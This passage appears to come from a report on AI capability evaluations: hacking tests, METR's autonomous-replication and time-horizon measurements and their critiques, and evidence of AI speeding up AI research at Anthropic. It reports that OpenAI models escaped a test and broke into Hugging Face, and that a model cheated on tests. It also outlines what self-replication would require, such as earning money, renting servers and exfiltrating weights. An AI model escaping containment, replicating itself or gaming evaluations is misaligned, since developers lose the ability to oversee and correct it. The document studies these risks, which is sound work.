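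Events outside the tests point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after escaping an internal test. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the prime minister called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. But an attack counts as AI-assisted even if people did most of the work, and organisations may have become more likely to report AI's involvement. These events don't show how often a model carries out a whole attack alone.

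Developers' safeguards may not protect these organisations for long. They don't restrict someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and runs it on their own computers. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. Haigh put the gap at 4 to 6 months and expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

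The NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also recommends that they:

- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need to be on it, and keep a record of what remains exposed and who is responsible for it
- fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, not days
- replace or take offline old exposed systems that they can't scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that someone may already have broken into them
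- use passkeys (a replacement for passwords that is harder to steal) where possible, and give administrator accounts extra protection
- monitor continuously for signs of an intrusion
- keep tested backups, and practise isolating and recovering systems

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. Most of it makes a network harder to enter or limits the damage afterwards, whoever the attacker is. Monitoring addresses the part of an attack that Zero Energy didn't test. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports Haigh's view that defenders could detect attacks like these, but that detection helps only if they react in time. A team that checked its alerts once a day could easily have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run until it was too late.

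## Tests of autonomy: replication and long tasks

The Zero Energy runs ended as soon as a model had the administrator's credential. How much more a model could do after that without human direction depends on its autonomy. Testers first measured autonomy by giving models the tasks a model would have to complete to keep itself running and spread. METR later used a more general measure, the length of the tasks a model can finish.

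### Surviving without the developer

ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for autonomous replication in early 2023. Its follow-up study that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, added adaptation, which means coping with new obstacles. A system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation can do four things without human help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
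- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own parameters and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

METR left escaping from the developer off the list because someone else might do that part. If a thief steals a model's parameters, the model is already outside the developer's systems, and the thief can fine-tune it to be better at keeping itself running there. If the definition had required escape, a model that couldn't break out but could keep itself running outside would have counted as incapable, and that result would have been useless after a theft.

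The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped their test environment, but that doesn't show that they could have earned money and paid for servers.

METR worried mainly that nobody can reliably estimate the limits of what such a system might do. An ordinary test gives a model a few hours or days, but thousands or millions of copies running for years could spend their income on more copies, fine-tune themselves and perhaps train more advanced successors. At that scale, even simple crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage.

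The study tested four agents, which METR built from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude. The simplest agent could only run commands, while the others could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of the model. Each agent tried each of twelve tasks once. The easiest was searching a computer's files for a password. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service and finding the email addresses of two new employees at a company. METR thought two tasks were nearly as hard as replication itself: phishing a student's university password, with the student's consent, and fine-tuning a freely available language model to handle longer texts.

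METR gave the agents logins for most of the tasks because agents often failed to open accounts with email providers and similar services. Without the logins, many runs would have stopped there, and METR would have learned nothing from them about the later steps.

All twelve tasks were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so a system that could replicate should complete most or all of them. The agents completed only the easiest. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but they couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up during complex tasks. METR concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt.

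This is an inability argument, and METR acknowledged that it applied only to those four agents. Better fine-tuning or scaffolds could produce stronger agents from the same models. METR also acknowledged that the argument gave no good assurance about the next generation, such as models trained with 100 times the effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms), unless developers ran further tests during training.

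### Later replication tests

Britain's AISI built a larger set of tests, RepliBench, published in April 2025. It has 86 tasks in four areas: getting resources, copying a model's parameters out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying on those machines for a long time. Unlike METR's definition, RepliBench includes part of a model's escape from the developer's systems.

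The best models of the time could do many of the tasks involved in replication, such as renting servers, writing programs that spread themselves, and copying parameters out of systems with simple protections. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI judged that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later reported that success on simplified replication tasks rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, from a small fraction to more than half.

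Success on separate tasks is still weaker evidence that a model can replicate itself than a single run through all of them. If replication took five steps and a model had an 80% chance of completing each, with no second attempts, it would complete all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Whether it gets second attempts depends largely on its ability to recover from mistakes, which the agents of 2023 lacked.

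### How METR measures task length

A list of completed replication tasks doesn't show how far a model is from managing the rest, and ordinary benchmarks don't help much either. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's researchers complained that models saturate benchmarks ever faster, and that no common scale connected the weak models of 2019 with those of 2025. Designers also often pick problems because current models fail them, which makes models look worse compared with people. METR instead measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

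The first version had 170 automatically scored tasks in three groups. The shortest are 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files contains a script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of these, fixing the input files for a molecular simulation, takes 9 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

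METR then paid people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. It collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average.

Next, METR runs a model on the same tasks in a scaffold, now six times on each, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes people, the model's chance of success is

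P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The fitting procedure estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one from psychological testing in which success depends on ability minus difficulty, with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty.

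The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

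METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. By contrast, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. By these estimates, the model's odds of success, which are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, fall from 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks to 1 to 1 on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. In METR's formula, every doubling of a task's length divides the odds by the same number, e^β.

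Going from 27 minutes to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27), or about 3.42, doublings. The odds fall by a factor of 4 over that distance, so

e^(3.42β) = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.405 and e^β ≈ 1.5.

Each doubling of task length therefore reduces the odds of success by only a third. The model's predicted chance of success is 60% at 2 hours 25 minutes, 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 40% at 9 hours 38 minutes. Because the odds fall so slowly, a large gain in reliability requires a much shorter task. Kwa and colleagues had found that 80% horizons were typically about five times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly 11 times shorter.

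The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low standard when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. METR replies that trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. One faulty task in a hundred would spoil the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but this figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

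The success rate that matters depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% rate may be enough for a hacker who can easily try again, but a model trying to survive on rented servers might lose everything through one mistake.

### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly an hour by March 2025. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and re-estimated some of the horizons. The table lists some of these horizons in minutes.

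| Model | First estimate | New estimate | Confidence interval for new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Most of the changes came from the choice of tasks and chance. Estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Counting only from 2024, it was 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks are a slightly different mixture and the new set is better overall.

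By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 10 in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the old doubling time of seven months.

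Kwa and colleagues had extended the older, slower trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching that from 27 hours would take about 2.6 more doublings, which is a year and a half at the old rate and less than ten months at the new one.

Any such projection assumes that the pace will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already reported the faster growth early in 2026, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and the post argued that this share can't keep rising for ever. The November estimate still corresponds to tenfold growth a year.

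### Too few long tasks

METR can find where a model's success rate falls below 50% only if some tasks are too hard for the model. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on five of them, and METR used estimates for the others.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already close to the limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The 27-hour result in November confirmed her expectation, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

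In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so one more success or failure could have moved the estimate by hours. METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks. Marcus was therefore right that the chart had plenty of room left at 80% success, although some commentators thought the model had broken it. Testers could still use the chart to compare models, but not to tell how long a task would have to be before a model usually failed, which anyone relying on an inability argument would want to know.

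The new tasks in November raised the limit of what the tests can measure, but long tasks are expensive to make and to time. AISI had the same problem with its hacking tasks. Cheating by models also makes the results less certain, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that they are too contrived to support conclusions about real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own account of how its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Hardly any penalise mistakes or require an agent to economise on a scarce resource, and none involve working with or against other agents.

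This objection is particularly relevant to replication. A model running on rented servers would have to make its money last while people tried to find it and shut it down. A 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks doesn't show that a model could do this, but it weakens one reason for doubting it, which was that models failed partway through long tasks.

To test how much tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their performance had improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This suggests that results on tidy tasks overstate what models can do now but not how fast they are improving. However, even METR's messier tasks are fairly tidy, so the test can't show what happens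 with much harder cases.

METR has since found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically. For its November update, it also added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

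Work outside METR gives a similar impression. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Marcus also complains that the chart covers only software. METR agrees that the chart does not measure all intellectual work, and although it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

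### Whose working time

The whole measurement uses human completion times as its units, and those times come from fewer people than the number of tasks suggests. Of 558 human attempts at tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 succeeded. Witkin calls the sample very small, and biased because METR drew it from its own contacts.

METR acknowledges that its task times are probably too long for people who know a project well, because its contractors start with no background knowledge, like a new employee. When contractors fixed some problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours but might take an experienced colleague 15 minutes.

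Another error makes the horizons too short. METR averages the times of only successful human attempts, but someone who gave up after six hours would have needed even longer to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would also shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals normally differ.

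The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same number scales every model's horizon equally and doesn't change the rate of growth. An error that varied with task length would change it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the longest times would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

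### Data from inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's benchmark is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

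Part of this gap arises because the figures are based on different people's time. If a task takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes, and newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, METR's contractors might take between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam also compared the company figures with extrapolations rather than direct measurements of the same models. The extrapolations use a rule of thumb to convert a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons, so any error in the rule affects the ratio.

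Naam further argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than in the forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both can be true. Drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each pair of results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but it is plausible that the agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks and hardly more dependable on short ones. METR found that the 50% and 80% trends are similar, but that may not hold for this kind of work.

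### The lack of a natural scale

Even if every human time were exactly right, it would still be unclear what a doubling of the horizon means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares capability with temperature. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to ask whether warming is speeding up. But nobody has a scale for AI capability on which equal steps are known to be equal.

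Few people believe that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours of human work to 12, was a bigger advance than everything before it, as it would be if each extra hour counted equally. On a logarithmic scale, the step is a little over one doubling, about the same as going from 5 minutes to 12. Epoch's index of benchmark scores shows roughly steady progress while METR's chart curves steeply upwards over the same period, and Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

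METR makes a narrower claim than many people who share its chart. It found that an exponential curve fits the horizons, which measure task length, much better than a straight line does. Lewis's objection is consistent with that finding, and with the conclusion that a model with a much longer horizon is probably more capable. But it does show that the chart doesn't prove capability itself is growing exponentially.

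There is also direct evidence that equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models, so some of the apparent speed of that period may come from the scale. The easier range can't explain the growth since March 2025, which has all been above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty does rise steadily.

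## Tests of AI research ability

Seven of the tasks in METR's first time-horizon study came from RE-Bench, METR's test of how well models do AI research. Shevlane and colleagues included this ability in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, alongside hacking and weapons. It does no direct harm, but it could bring the other dangerous abilities sooner than anyone can prepare for them.

### The argument and its weak points

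The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do, or greatly speed up, much of the work of AI research.
2. Faster work makes models improve faster.
3. The improvements include dangerous abilities.
4. Protections against those abilities don't speed up as much.

Faster AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before protections against them are ready. Suppose a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen is 18 months away at the present pace, and good protections will take a year to build. If research doubles in speed but the protective work doesn't, the model will arrive after nine months, three months before the protections. Tests have already fallen behind in this way, as when models solved AISI's Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it.

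The main reason to doubt that models can do enough of the research is that it requires judgement. Researchers have to choose which experiments are worth running, notice when a good result comes from a bug, and drop ideas that aren't working. Epoch AI points out that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, so models may have improved less at other tasks.

But models don't have to do all the research to speed it up. If they did 60% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and left the other 40% alone, the researcher would get through everything

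1/(0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2 times as fast.

Even with infinitely fast help, research would be only 2.5 times as fast, because 40% of the work would take as long as before. The need for judgement can therefore limit the speedup for a long time and still allow research to become twice as fast. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly well before it is fully automated.

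Computing power is the usual objection to the second premise. Researchers test ideas by training models, and having more ideas doesn't give a company more chips to try them on. Economists often describe this kind of situation with the formula

R = L^a · C^(1−a),

where R is the rate of progress, L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much labour matters. METR's Thomas Kwa guessed in July 2026 that a company's overall progress would double when its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. In this formula that corresponds to an a of about 0.55, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2.

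The more alarming versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this compresses many years of progress into months. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose a generation takes 12 months, and each new one doubles the research a company gets done per month, but the generation after it needs 1.5 times as much research. The next generation then takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, the one after that less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each generation instead needs three times as much research as the last, the next one takes 18 months and progress slows.

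If each generation doubles only the labour, while computing power stays fixed, research per month grows by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The 9 months become slightly more than 12, and the acceleration disappears. Companies keep buying chips, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

The least doubtful step is that faster progress would bring dangerous abilities, at least for hacking, which has improved along with programming. This is less clear for abilities that a computer can't easily score. The same models could also speed up safety research, and some safeguards are only software. Other safeguards depend on organisations replacing old systems, testers building new tests and legislatures passing laws, all at more or less the usual speed. A company could also choose to develop its models more slowly than it is able to. NDTV's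 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly.

Tests can't settle most of this, but they can help with the first two premises.

### Models against human experts

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven open-ended research-engineering problems, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its result, or writing efficient low-level code for a graphics chip. Each comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0. A strong solution by the problem's author scores 1, and higher scores are possible. METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, who had eight hours each, and gave AI agents the same problems and hardware.

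The result depended on the time allowed. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, which METR simulated by taking the best of several experts' attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The agents worked by trying many solutions. According to METR, they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts, and most were no improvement, but a few were excellent. On the graphics-chip problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview each found a solution that beat every expert's. This approach needs a score that shows which attempt is the good one, and in much real research the hard part is finding out how well a solution performs. When METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it was impressed by the model's results on the part of RE-Bench that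 shows how well a solution really performs.

Those models are long out of date. By April 2026, agents could do some programming jobs that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. RE-Bench uses optimisation tasks, where the goal is to get the best achievable score, so the experts' advantage on longer attempts has mostly gone.

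Models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but the update still lists judgement as a weakness. The evaluation designs that METR's staff considered useless came from one of these tasks. In March, METR found a similar gap in ordinary programming, where software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' contributions that passed the automatic tests.

This is good evidence that models can do a lot of the engineering in AI research. It is weaker evidence about research as a whole, since METR had already picked the problem, written down what counted as success and checked that there was something to find. METR also compared the models with the people it could recruit, who may be less skilled than the best researchers at the leading companies.

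### What the same money buys

An agent's score also depends on how much it spends, and so does a person's. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that takes this into account, called the expenditure horizon. Testers estimate how much improvement people achieve for a given sum, and how much an agent achieves for the same sum, counting wages, tokens and the computing power for experiments. If H(x) and A(x) are the performance of people and agents on a budget of x dollars, the horizon is the budget x* at which

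A(x*) = H(x*).

Agents achieve more than people on a small budget, but they tend to make most of their progress early and then stall. People start slowly but keep improving, so they achieve more on a larger budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. METR had explained in April that the contest is suitable because training a language model is real AI research, and because many people have contributed over a long period, which gives a rough record of how much effort each gain took. Agents can compete under comparable conditions and might set new records.

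Each further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A horizon of $0 means that people were more cost-effective at any budget. At the current rate, $3,300 of human work would produce a little more than a 1% improvement, so the best agent was worth using only for very small gains. The Decoder compares these sums with the estimated $250,000 of human effort put into the contest in total.

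Redwood Research reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from other data, calculating that models complete tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. Those tasks have a defined endpoint that the people who set them knew was reachable. An agent can complete such tasks cheaply and still be poor value for improving a speedrun record, because earlier contributors have already made the easy gains and a further one may require a new idea.

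The speedrun results may not reflect the current state of AI research. METR called its agent runs preliminary, and the newest models in them were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had already come out when The Decoder wrote about the results. The agents also worked alone, whereas most AI researchers who use agents direct them.

### Trials with working developers

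METR's best-known experiment studied people using AI in their ordinary jobs. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, meaning software whose code is public. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, each of which would take an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and still thought afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

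The developers knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain than most people, and they used tools from early 2025. The slowdown therefore doesn't show how AI affects researchers now. The gap between what the developers believed and their measured times remains more relevant, because so much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its update of February 2026, METR estimated that tasks took the new developers about 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more, which is compatible with no effect. However, METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing the developers and tasks that AI was likely to speed up most. AI had become so useful that some developers didn't want to take part if it meant doing half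 of their tasks without it, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help.

Timing also became harder. METR mentions developers who run several agents at once. If someone starts three agents on three tasks and reads email while the agents work, it isn't obvious how many minutes to count toward each task.

METR has since tried cheaper substitutes. In one, a language model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR used these estimates to calculate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. It treats these figures as an upper limit on the gain in productivity, because people hand agents many tasks they would not otherwise have done.

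Kwa gives an extreme case of this. AI might make people 20 times as fast at writing minor programs worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal work, so their output would be worth between one and four times as much as before. A survey that METR published in May therefore asked separately about speed and value. The 349 technical workers surveyed typically thought that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to be sceptical of numbers that large.

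A METR pilot from 30 November 2026 avoids some of these problems. All participants had eight hours of their own working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI or could choose the task. However, the method only measures how much more one model helps than another.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

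The argument for danger is about whether a company's models are improving faster, which none of these methods measures. METR examined this directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the report on 5 November.

Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, the amount of code its teams wrote, spending on agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes much of METR's account of this access and its results.

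METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the scores. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

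The case for a lasting change of pace depends heavily on those unreleased models. As thezvi points out, anyone looking only at public models could argue that there was just a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. Outsiders can't test them, so they have to trust the company's scores and METR's interpretation of those scores.

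The index has other weaknesses, some of which METR itself lists. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look higher. Lewis's objection to METR's time-horizon chart also applies here, because the same models might show more or less acceleration on a different scale.

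#### How much of it is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in 2024, when AI could do little research. That acceleration seems to have come with the first reasoning models. METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started increasing its training compute faster. It concluded that AI's help probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, although other causes played a large part in late 2025.

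METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI still helps mainly as an assistant to people. METR saw some signs that research done entirely by AI will soon play a larger role.

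Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had even misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower.

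But if the 12 is right, then with an a of 0.55 and no extra computing power, the company would progress about 4 times as fast (12^0.55). That is well above anything the benchmark scores suggest, so either the employees overestimate their gains or the obstacles are larger than Kwa assumed. Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

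METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. If that is right, it removes one of the better reasons for doubting the argument. But METR says it isn't confident, and it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it was allowed to say so.

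Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, explained the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risk worse. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check, and said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them match his.

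The reason is fair, since a published recipe for faster AI research would cause the acceleration that the evaluation is meant to warn about. Readers can still inspect the argument from benchmark scores, at least in outline, but they mostly have to take METR's word on AI's share of the acceleration and on the missing bottlenecks. Those two points matter more for what happens next. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and NDTV reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

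On 5 November METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Other companies haven't had a comparable study. In late November, METR discussed new figures from OpenAI on how well its models predict text during their initial training. The prediction error has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This suggests the acceleration isn't limited to Anthropic, but the figures don't show the cause, and METR asked for more data. Naam's case against rapid change rests on figures from OpenAI and Google. It mostly leaves out Anthropic because the company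 hasn't published data of the same quality.

### Why the results differ

Within two years, METR found that some AI agents beat experts and others were hardly worth their cost, and that AI slowed down a group of developers but sped up a company. These findings differ partly because they come from different times. The developers in early 2025 used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic's researchers in October 2026 used models that the public still doesn't have.

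The results could disagree even if METR had taken them all on the same day, because speeding up some tasks speeds up a researcher's whole job by less, and the company's progress by less still. The researcher from earlier, who does 60% of the work ten times as fast with AI help, becomes 2.2 times as productive. If all the company's researchers gain as much and its computing power stays the same, the company progresses about 2.2^0.55, or 1.5, times as fast. A benchmark of only the tasks in that 60% would show a tenfold gain, while an experiment on only the other 40% would show no gain.

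Once programming takes little effort, researchers may also run experiments that weren't worth the trouble before, and a trial with a fixed list of tasks can't measure this change. The expenditure horizon misses it too, because it measures when an agent can replace a person, not what the two can do together. METR's study of Anthropic includes all these effects, but it can't separate them cleanly, and it detects an acceleration only after models have improved.

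## Measuring how much a model helps a person

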